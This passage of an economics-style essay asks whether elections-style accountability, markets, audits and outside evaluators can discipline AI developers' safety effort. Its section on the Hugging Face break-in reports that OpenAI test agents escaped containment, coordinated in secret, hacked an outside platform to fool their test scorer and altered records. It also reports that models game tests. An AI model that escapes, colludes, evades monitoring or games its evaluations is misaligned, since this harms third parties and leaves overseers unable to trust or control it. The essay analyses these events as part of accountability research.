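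Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tried to measure how much courts and elections each do to reduce corruption. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery, so mayors can't predict when auditors will come. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities on their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. A past audit reduced the number of corrupt acts by 7.9 per cent. They then fitted a model of mayors and voters to the data to estimate how much the audit program as a whole reduced corruption in each of three ways.

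| How audits reduce corruption | Estimated reduction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors fear legal penalties | 13.8% | 72% |
| Mayors fear losing the next election | 5.3% | 28% |
| Voters keep less corrupt mayors | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

The last row understates the effect of selection. Only 30 per cent of the mayors in the sample were in their second term, and auditors had visited only a tenth of those during the previous term. Within that group, selection reduced corruption by 2.4 per cent. The two-term limit also gives voters just one chance to keep or dismiss each mayor, whereas selection in the replacement model relies on repeated chances.

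The 28 per cent is likewise only the part of the audits' effect that works through elections. Ferraz and Finan's comparison suggests that elections also restrain mayors without audits.

The replacement model leaves out legal penalties, which account for the largest effect in the table. In Brazil, an audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent, and mayors convicted of misconduct cannot run for any office for at least five years. Avis and colleagues found no clear difference between how first-term and second-term mayors responded to a past audit. This also points to legal penalties, but the estimates are imprecise. If AI developers respond in the same way, audits that can lead to fines or bans would raise safety effort more than audits that only inform customers.

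Audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as storing food or medical equipment improperly. Neglecting safety testing may be more like mismanagement than corruption. If so, the corruption figures could overstate how much audits would improve developers' safety effort.

### When one audit affects the neighbours

In the replacement model, incumbents respond only to their own records, but real mayors also react to what happens nearby. Avis and colleagues found that in Brazilian municipalities with local AM radio, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. They found no such effect in places without local media, so mayors probably learned from the news that audits were a real risk.

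*Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance* (Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao, 2023) reports the opposite effect in Puerto Rico, where findings of corruption against a municipality's own mayor or vice-mayor rose by 34 per cent when two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had timely audits. Its explanation is that mayors care about their standing among other mayors. On this account, honesty earns respect where most mayors are corrupt because it is rare, and it earns less when audits make neighbouring mayors more honest. Auditors found corruption in 64 per cent of the audits in the study, so honest mayors were a minority.

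If AI developers influence each other in either of these ways, scrutiny of one company could make its rivals more careful or less careful, and we can't tell which from the replacement model.

### Governors who cannot run again

Limits on how long US governors can serve have varied between states and over time. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2006), in *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits*, used this variation to separate discipline from selection. The table shows the comparisons that make this possible.

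| Governor | Has already won re-election | Can run again |
|---|---|---|
| Only term, under a one-term limit | No | No |
| Second term, under a two-term limit | Yes | No |
| Second term, with no limit | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the first two governors faces another election, so a difference in their performance suggests selection. The second and third have both won re-election, so a difference in their performance suggests discipline. The published version of the study, *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), uses the same reasoning.

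Alt and colleagues found signs that elections both motivate governors and select more able ones. Economic growth was lower under governors who could not run again, especially those in their only term. Taxes and spending fell as governors gained seniority, but were higher under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could. These are imperfect measures of effort, since some voters want more public spending. The selection is also for ability rather than motivation, and some of that apparent ability may come from practice, since second-term governors have already served a full term.

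The distinction helps explain a puzzle in earlier research. Besley and Case found in 1995 that states spent 14 dollars more per person when the governor could not run again, but the effect changed dramatically when they added later years. Alt and colleagues point out that 70 per cent of governors who could not run again were in their first term at the start of the period, and only 5 per cent by the end. Most of the later governors had already been re-elected, so the effect may have changed because the mix of governors changed, rather than because governors began to respond differently to term limits.

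Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2015), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, assume that governors are either good types or opportunists, as in the replacement model. They estimate the share of each from data on governors between 1982 and 2012, using job approval to measure performance. The main estimates are:

- 52 per cent of governors are good types.
- The chance of a second term leads 27 per cent of the others to make a high effort in their first, which raises the share of first-term governors who do so from 52 to 65 per cent.
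- Allowing a second term improves voters' welfare by 4.2 per cent, and more than half of this comes from discipline.
- Allowing a third term would lead 61 per cent of the others to work in their first term and 26 per cent in their second.

The 52 per cent comes from fitting a model to approval ratings, and nobody observed the governors' motives. A merely incompetent governor could also count as an opportunist. Still, the estimates support the replacement model's prediction that opportunists work harder when they have more potential time in office to lose.

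Discipline also makes selection less effective, as the model implies. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that opportunists who imitate good types reduce the benefit of selection by about 40 per cent. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a two-term limit can make voters better off because a politician with less to gain from re-election is more likely to act on their own preferences, which reveals those preferences to voters. Theorem 1 is an extreme version of this trade-off, since it guarantees successful selection only when full discipline is impossible.

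Overall, though, term limits appear to make voters worse off. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that allowing a third term would improve voters' welfare by a further 2.8 per cent, and Avis and colleagues cite an estimate by Sieg and Yoon that term limits reduce welfare by 6 per cent.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Safety effort is more like disaster preparedness than honest bookkeeping, because its main purpose is to prevent harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election results with government disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand. The paper estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so voters failed to reward the more valuable kind of spending.

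The paper attributes this to voters' short-sightedness. But even careful voters would learn little from a year without a disaster. In the earlier made-up example, the accident rate is 0.5 per cent a year with effort and 2 per cent without it. If opportunists shirk, a year without an accident raises a newcomer's reputation from 20 to only 20.2 per cent, and ten such years raise it to 22.5. One accident lowers a newcomer's reputation to 6 per cent. Voters could learn more by looking at budgets as well as results, since preparedness spending is public, but a developer's spending on safety often isn't.

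In the replacement model, discipline can survive without rewards for prevention as long as people punish accidents. Rewarding relief is a bigger problem, because an opportunist who expects that reward has less reason to pay for prevention. A president who neglects preparedness may win back votes after a flood by sending generous aid, and a developer might win back customers by responding well to an accident it should have prevented.

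## Who can replace an AI developer, and would they do it over safety?

Voters can remove a politician from office in one election, but an AI developer that loses a customer keeps the others and can go on building and selling the same models. Removing the developer as completely would require nearly all of its customers to leave, or its investors or staff to abandon it.

Suppose, as a made-up case, that a share m of a developer's business would leave for good after its first accident, and the rest would stay whatever happened. The developer sells the same model to everyone, so it has to pay for safety effort across its whole business to protect the part that might leave. Once that part has gone, an opportunist has no reason to make any effort. The limit on the interest rate at which an opportunist works becomes

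(1 − δ)/δ ≤ (m − κ)(q0 − q1)/κ − q1

The earlier accident formula is the special case m = 1, in which everyone would leave. The table uses the same numbers as before (κ = 0.1, q1 = 0.005 and q0 = 0.02, with yearly periods).

| Share of the business that would leave | Highest yearly interest rate at which an opportunist works |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 13% or less | none |

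A developer that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would put effort into safety only if an accident put nearly half of its business at risk. Selection is also weaker, because an opportunist stays in business after losing its most careful customers.

An election also changes the officeholder for everyone, including people who voted the other way, whereas a customer who leaves a developer switches only for themselves. That is enough if they are worried about getting bad medical advice. But if they are worried that criminals will use the model for fraud, leaving does almost nothing, because the criminals can keep using it.

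### How much customers care

Customers who care little about safety can fall into Myerson's trap and keep a developer they know is shirking. If a customer values a period of safety effort at only w, where w is between 0 and 1, c/w replaces c in Kartik and colleagues' model.

In another made-up example, 30 per cent of newcomers are good types, the switching cost c is 0.05 and w is 0.1, so c/w is 0.5. If opportunists always shirk, a customer who is certain that their developer shirks will still stay, because switching raises their chance of having a developer who works by only 0.3, which is less than c/w. They would leave only if opportunistic newcomers worked at least 29 per cent of the time, or if w were above 0.17.

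Besides the trouble of moving, users who switch developers may have to accept a worse model. For example, a programmer who switches to a more careful developer may get a model that writes worse code.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Customers probably care more about safety when they would be the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents, which harm a firm's customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. The table paraphrases Trout's examples for advanced AI and counts an accident as large if it causes more than $100 million in harm.

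| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user comes to minor harm by following a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a customer's widely used platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers who know that a product might hurt them will pay less for it, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Third parties can't apply this pressure because they don't buy the product. In the last example, customers can't either, because the model isn't on sale yet.

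Studies of other industries support the distinction. A firm's share price usually falls when news of its misconduct comes out. Part of the fall reflects the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors expect. Economists treat the rest as a reputational penalty, the value the firm loses because people no longer trust it. If a firm's shares lose $50 million in value and investors expect $50 million in such costs, the reputational penalty is zero.

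Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that shareholders lost significant sums when firms broke environmental rules, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so there was no significant reputational penalty. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this result and found the same in more recent cases, though Wehrly worked on both studies. Average legal penalties had risen but had become smaller relative to the firms' market value, so the law had become a weaker threat and reputation had not made up the difference.

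The results are very different when a firm harms the people it deals with. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. The regulators disclosed nothing about a case until they had set the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine, and they came from cases in which firms had harmed customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues report that most earlier research, which Karpoff surveyed in 2012, shows the same pattern.

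Larger firms also suffered smaller reputational losses in the same study. This is evidence against relying on reputation to discipline the biggest AI developers, though bank customers may differ from chatbot users.

Some evidence points the other way. *Hacking corporate reputations* finds that share prices fall by 1 to 1.5 per cent around data breaches, with similar falls for 2,700 other events that damaged firms' reputations. Expected legal costs could explain part of these falls, and a data breach often harms customers. But the study finds that more customers leave after the other events, which legal costs would not explain.

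All of these studies deal with misconduct that became public, so they show how people respond once they know about it. The response to shirking that stays hidden can only be weaker.

### The case for market discipline

Still, much of what can go wrong with AI harms customers, and markets give developers some reason to prevent that harm. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their AI provider, the provider can charge more for a safer AI system because the agencies lose money when the system makes mistakes.

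The provider has to share the gain from safety training with its customers. Suppose extra training costs the provider 600 and saves each of ten agencies 100. The agencies save 1,000 in total, so the training is worthwhile. But if the provider negotiates with each agency separately and gets half of what that agency saves, it receives only 500 and doesn't do the training. With thirteen agencies it would receive 650 and go ahead. (The numbers are made up, but Tsoy's model works this way.) A provider with many business customers therefore has more reason to invest in safety, because one round of training benefits all of them.

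Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed. Charging by use raises the agencies' costs and reduces their sales, which leaves a smaller gain to share.

A careful developer might also make its rivals more careful. Trout reviews economic models in which firms selling close substitutes improve safety to take customers from each other, and sometimes spend more on it than is worthwhile. If two AI assistants are otherwise similar and one becomes noticeably safer, the other's developer has to catch up or lose business.

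But competition can also reduce safety in these models. If safety research is a fixed cost that firms pay before selling anything, having more competitors leaves each firm with fewer sales to recover it from. Reputation also becomes less effective as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. Firms tend to fall further short of the right amount of care when customers can see less of a product's safety.

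Trout concludes that the effects are mixed for product accidents, and that markets provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for a few major developers, provided by an insurer that specialises in catastrophic risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in this proposal, but the British evidence on fines supports the distinction between the two kinds of accident.

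### Consumers who use several assistants

Consumers can easily switch between AI assistants, and many already use more than one. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82 per cent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 53 per cent at least three. Most respondents came from online communities interested in technology, and about 80 per cent used AI daily, so the figures for all users are probably lower.

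If switching is easy, even customers who care little about safety could leave a developer that neglects it. In the example with w = 0.1, lowering the switching cost c from 0.05 to 0.005 would lower c/w from 0.5 to 0.05, and the customer would then leave a developer known to shirk.

It is less clear that people would switch assistants over safety. Awan and colleagues asked users to rate nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including answer quality, speed and value for money, but not safety. The closest item was content policy, which was the top reason only for users of Grok, the assistant made by xAI. Awan and colleagues think Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive.

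When asked about their frustrations, 22 per cent of respondents mentioned made-up answers and 15 per cent mentioned censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. The first group wants developers to take more care to avoid made-up answers, which would protect users. For the second group, some safeguards make the product worse, so w may be negative. A developer that loosened those safeguards might gain their business.

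Using several assistants also makes leaving less final. A user who is annoyed with one developer can send more questions to another for a month and then gradually return.

The four popular apps that Fradkin (2025) examined in *Demand for LLMs* also used several AI models each. The apps were on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to models from many developers. In early 2025, new models gained users within weeks, but not always from rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have drawn users mainly from Anthropic's previous model, while use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an obvious fall in the use of competing models.

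Market shares can change quickly. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) estimates that closed models (those whose parameters are not public) from four leading US developers fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Yet the amount of text these models processed nearly tripled, because total use grew about eightfold. Unlike political office, a market can grow in this way, so a developer can lose much of its share and still have more business than before.

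### Businesses, investors and staff

Businesses have stronger reasons than most consumers to care about some kinds of safety. Taboga points out that banks, health-care providers, law firms and public bodies need proof that a supplier handles data properly, and they need a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong. A developer that carelessly leaks a bank's records could therefore lose a valuable contract.

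But businesses find it harder to leave. They may have connected an AI agent to their internal systems, set its permissions and built tests around one model's behavior. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, saving several million dollars. This shows a business will move if it has enough to gain, although Lindy moved because of price rather than safety.

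Unlike customers, investors can refuse to finance a developer, and those with enough votes can replace its managers. Replacing the managers is close to an election, because it changes the company's leadership for all its customers at once. However, investors who care only about profit will object to shirking only if they expect it to reduce the developer's profits. Shirking may not reduce profits if the victims are third parties and the legal penalties are small.

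Investors do respond to competition. Taboga examines market prices around the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best US models. Contracts tied to the future value of OpenAI's shares fell by 5 per cent and those for Anthropic by 1.8 per cent, while the shares of Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival, fell by 35 per cent. Other news affected markets in the same days, so Taboga doesn't consider it proven that the release caused these falls. Still, a developer thinking about delaying a model to test it more has to expect investors to notice what its rivals release in the meantime.

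Staff know the most about a developer's safety effort because they do the work. A developer would struggle if many of its researchers left together. But if only those who care most about safety leave, the remaining staff will care less on average, and the developer may become less careful.

### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Governments are large customers that can stop buying from a developer and tell others to stop too. In February 2026 the US government did both to Anthropic, in a dispute over limits the company had placed on its models.

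Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, replacing Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million.

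If refusing these uses counts as safety effort, the Pentagon dismissed a developer for making too much effort. The replacement model has no voters who dismiss a developer for that reason. If it did, opportunists would have even less reason to make an effort, and a developer could lose its position because of its reputation as a good type.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

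It is also unclear how much the two companies' terms differed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to how Anthropic insisted on them. Even so, other developers could conclude that they would suffer for publicly refusing a government's demands.

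### The ChatGPT boycott

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Users urged each other to cancel ChatGPT and posted instructions for moving to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, and *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Shopifreaks, 2026) gives later ones. The market shares in the table come from *Gen AI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026), which covers the seven leading chatbot apps.

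| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, and Claude reached first place in the US App Store |
| 28 February to 3 March | Daily US uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days |
| March | Uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier, and Claude's share of daily users rose from about 4% to 10% |
| April | Uninstalls were 132% higher than a year earlier |

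The effect on Claude was large and lasted at least through March. The effect on ChatGPT is harder to judge. Uninstalls rose by 295 per cent, but if few people normally delete the app, nearly four times as many is still a small share of its users. Lee reports that ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday of the announcement and by another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were only 2 per cent lower than the previous week. On the Monday, its daily users worldwide rose by 3 per cent. Comparisons with the previous year also overstate the reaction if more people now have the app.

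ChatGPT's share of daily users was already falling, and Claude's App Store ranking already rising, before the Pentagon dispute. ChatGPT's share fell for the fourth month in a row in March, to 38.7 per cent, from almost 52 per cent six months earlier. Claude had climbed from 124th place in late January to the top ten after a series of Super Bowl advertisements. The analytics company Similarweb warned that factors other than the dispute may have contributed to Claude's rise, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

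The boycott did not stop OpenAI from growing. The company had missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. That was two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The boycott's organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who only shared messages about it. That is about one for every 800 weekly users OpenAI reported in September. In the earlier example, an opportunist would not work to keep such a small share of its business.

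Still, the boycott is evidence that some customers will act over harm to other people, which the studies of share prices give little reason to expect. Autonomous weapons are more likely to harm people abroad than American ChatGPT users. But surveillance might affect those users themselves, and Axios reports that some people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Concern about how the military would use AI was nonetheless central to the campaign.

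The backlash also seems to have affected OpenAI's leaders, since Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy". A developer might avoid a similar contract in future even if it lost few users over the last one.

The users were reacting to a policy they could see. OpenAI itself had announced the agreement, a rival had just publicly refused the same customer, and anyone could understand the difference without knowing how either company tests its models. If a developer quietly cut its red-teaming from three weeks to one, its users would have no announcement to react to.

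## What can outsiders see of a developer's safety effort?

Outsiders usually have to infer a developer's safety effort from accidents, company reports, ratings, leaks and independent evaluations. As in the election model, each of these signals is useful only if it appears at different rates for developers that put effort into safety and those that shirk.

In the table's made-up example, one developer in five is a good type, so every developer starts with a reputation of 20 per cent. The example also assumes that opportunists shirk.

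| Signal | Chance if the developer works | Chance if it shirks | Reputation if the signal appears | Reputation if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident becomes public | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| The developer publishes a reassuring safety report | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| An outside rater gives it a good grade | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| An employee reveals neglected testing | 1% | 10% | 2% | 22% |
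| An evaluator with inside access finds its testing adequate | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |

Accidents and whistleblowers can ruin a developer's reputation, but most years have neither. Staff see the safety effort directly, so a leak from them is strong evidence, but their silence is weak evidence because they may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs.

In the replacement model, voters see a result every period that the politician cannot edit. AI customers are less well informed, because the results a developer can't control, such as serious accidents, are rare, and the developer itself writes most of the information that is published regularly.

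### What developers report about themselves

Writing a reassuring safety report takes much less effort than doing the safety work that would justify it, so an opportunist will usually publish one too. Even an honest report may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

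Outside review can make such reports more informative. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had also seen material that ordinary readers had not: five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

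Ratings partly share this weakness, because raters depend on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index, asked developers whether they had commissioned outside tests before release. OpenAI answered that the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models, and that assessors received both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. This is better evidence than a general promise, since the testers could contradict it. But a shirking developer could commission a test, give the testers little time and release the model regardless of what they found.

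Checking whether a company has kept its commitments is harder than checking whether it has made them. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A customer who cannot see the testing has little basis for deciding who is right.

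### How the break-in at Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
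| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that someone has taken control of an internal system. They shut it down. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
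| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |

Outsiders therefore first heard of the break-in from the victim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took responsibility within two days of its own alert, which counts in its favour. But Hugging Face had made the break-in public by then, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed it otherwise. Outsiders also didn't know about the warnings in May and June.

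Outsiders had to wait longer for the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

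### What the break-in shows about earlier effort

An accident alone never proves that a developer shirked, but OpenAI's account also describes what its staff decided. Staff saw an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. They resumed testing two days after discovering that someone else controlled an internal system. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

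The same account also contains evidence of effort. OpenAI had monitoring tools, and its staff investigated the alerts and added new restrictions before resuming the tests. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself a form of safety effort, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. A developer that never ran such tests could not have had this accident. More testing makes such accidents more likely and better containment makes them less likely, so they are an ambiguous signal of overall effort, though OpenAI's record looks worse on containment than on testing.

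OpenAI also chose what to include in its report. Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and has less technical detail than the one Hugging Face published in July.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that:

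- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, so that they could fool it.
- Agents had altered small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined.

These findings concern the agents. The agreed scope excluded the topics that bear most directly on safety effort: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. An investigation of the agents' reasoning could have reached the same findings whether OpenAI had been careful and unlucky or had neglected containment for months.

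OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact anything non-public except the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them about 1,300 full records of the agents' activity. But the investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and their errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while.

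METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that affects anyone who investigates by invitation. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of knowingly testing dangerous technology without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta called the hack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of "80 known incidents".

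The number of incidents a developer records is hard to interpret, because a developer that looks carefully for misbehavior by its agents will know of more incidents than one that doesn't look. If outsiders punish developers for every recorded incident, an opportunist will record fewer.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He argues that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of the problem because the company has not been open about it.

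These are allegations, but the case could produce better evidence than OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, since courts can make companies hand over internal documents. Unlike METR's investigation, the lawsuit is directly about whether OpenAI took enough care. It could also lead to a penalty that doesn't depend on customers leaving.

### When customers blame the whole industry

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This has some support, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The incidents METR documented came from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

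If customers accept OpenAI's reply, they may blame the break-in on AI in general and trust every developer less. Developers would then share what economists call a collective reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Jean Tirole modeled how outsiders who observe a group's members imperfectly judge each one partly by the group's past conduct. If that conduct was bad, members gain less by behaving well because few people will trust them anyway, so the bad reputation can last.

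Trout applies the idea to AI by imagining an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Such an accident would damage every developer's reputation, which Trout describes as a collective action problem. A developer that shirks on safety keeps all the savings, while its rivals bear part of the damage.

To see how far this could weaken discipline, suppose there are ten developers, and customers abandon all of them after a serious accident at any one. As in the earlier accident example, κ = 0.1, and the yearly accident rate is 0.5 per cent with effort and 2 per cent without it.

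| How customers assign blame | Highest yearly interest rate at which an opportunist works |
|---|---|
| Only to the developer responsible | 13% |
| To all ten, and the other nine work | 8% |
| To all ten, and the other nine shirk | none |

In the last row, accidents at the other nine developers would more likely than not put a careful developer out of business within four years. That leaves so little future to protect that even an opportunist with unlimited patience would not work. A developer that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would therefore work if it expected its rivals to work, and shirk otherwise.

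Customers who can't do without AI would react differently, and might protect the careless developer. Suppose an accident lowers that developer's reputation to 6 per cent, and the switching cost is 0.05. If an untried rival still has a reputation of 20 per cent, switching raises expected effort by 0.14, which is more than the switching cost, so the customer leaves. If the accident also lowers the rival's reputation to 10 per cent, switching raises expected effort by only 0.04, so the customer stays.

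METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Logs that were comparable across companies would help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones. Minor incidents also happen often enough for people to learn from them before a disaster. But the logs would have to be honest, and someone would have to check them.

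### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more lasting access than METR had in August. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
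| What they can examine | Access like that of an employee | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

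Evaluators inside a company can observe effort directly instead of inferring it from rare accidents. If a developer cut its red-teaming from three weeks to one, the evaluators could see the change in the schedule, and they could see whether staff acted on an alert. In the replacement model, direct observation raises p, the accuracy of results. In the earlier table with κ = 0.3, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the required δ from 0.94 to 0.36.

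That assumes the public sees everything the evaluators find. Suppose the evaluators' verdict is right nine times in ten, but the developer can secretly remove some unfavourable findings, so that readers see a favourable report. The table continues the made-up example, with a starting reputation of 20 per cent and customers who leave after the first unfavourable report.

| Unfavourable findings that the developer removes | Reputation after a favourable report | Lowest δ at which an opportunist works |
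|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.36 |
| Half | 30% | 0.53 |
| Nine in ten | 21% | 0.85 |
| All | 20% | none |

An unfavourable report that does get published still lowers the developer's reputation to 3 per cent. But favourable reports lose their value, including those a careful developer has earned. A good type therefore has its own reason to give up control over what evaluators publish.

Redactions do less harm if readers know about them. METR states whether a company removed anything important, so readers can treat an unexplained gap as a warning. Limits on an evaluation's scope are harder to allow for, because an evaluator who never examined the safeguards has no finding to redact. A delayed report gives customers less chance to avoid a new model if they have already adopted it.

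Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot end their access because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas an AI developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily may be able to. But once several developers allow such access, refusing it becomes a bad sign, which puts some pressure on the others to allow it too.

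### When checking is expensive

Kartik and colleagues assume that voters see results automatically, but customers of an AI developer may have to spend time or money to learn anything. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it, and defines trust as checking less often.

Developers in this model choose between safe and unsafe products. Safety costs extra, while unsafe developers face a penalty from regulators. Some users always adopt the product without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check in every round and stop using a product that they find to be unsafe, or check until they have seen enough safe rounds and then only occasionally. Successful strategies spread as people copy them. Bashir and colleagues also study users and developers who learn from their own experience, and they find three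 lasting outcomes:

- Developers offer unsafe products and nobody adopts them.
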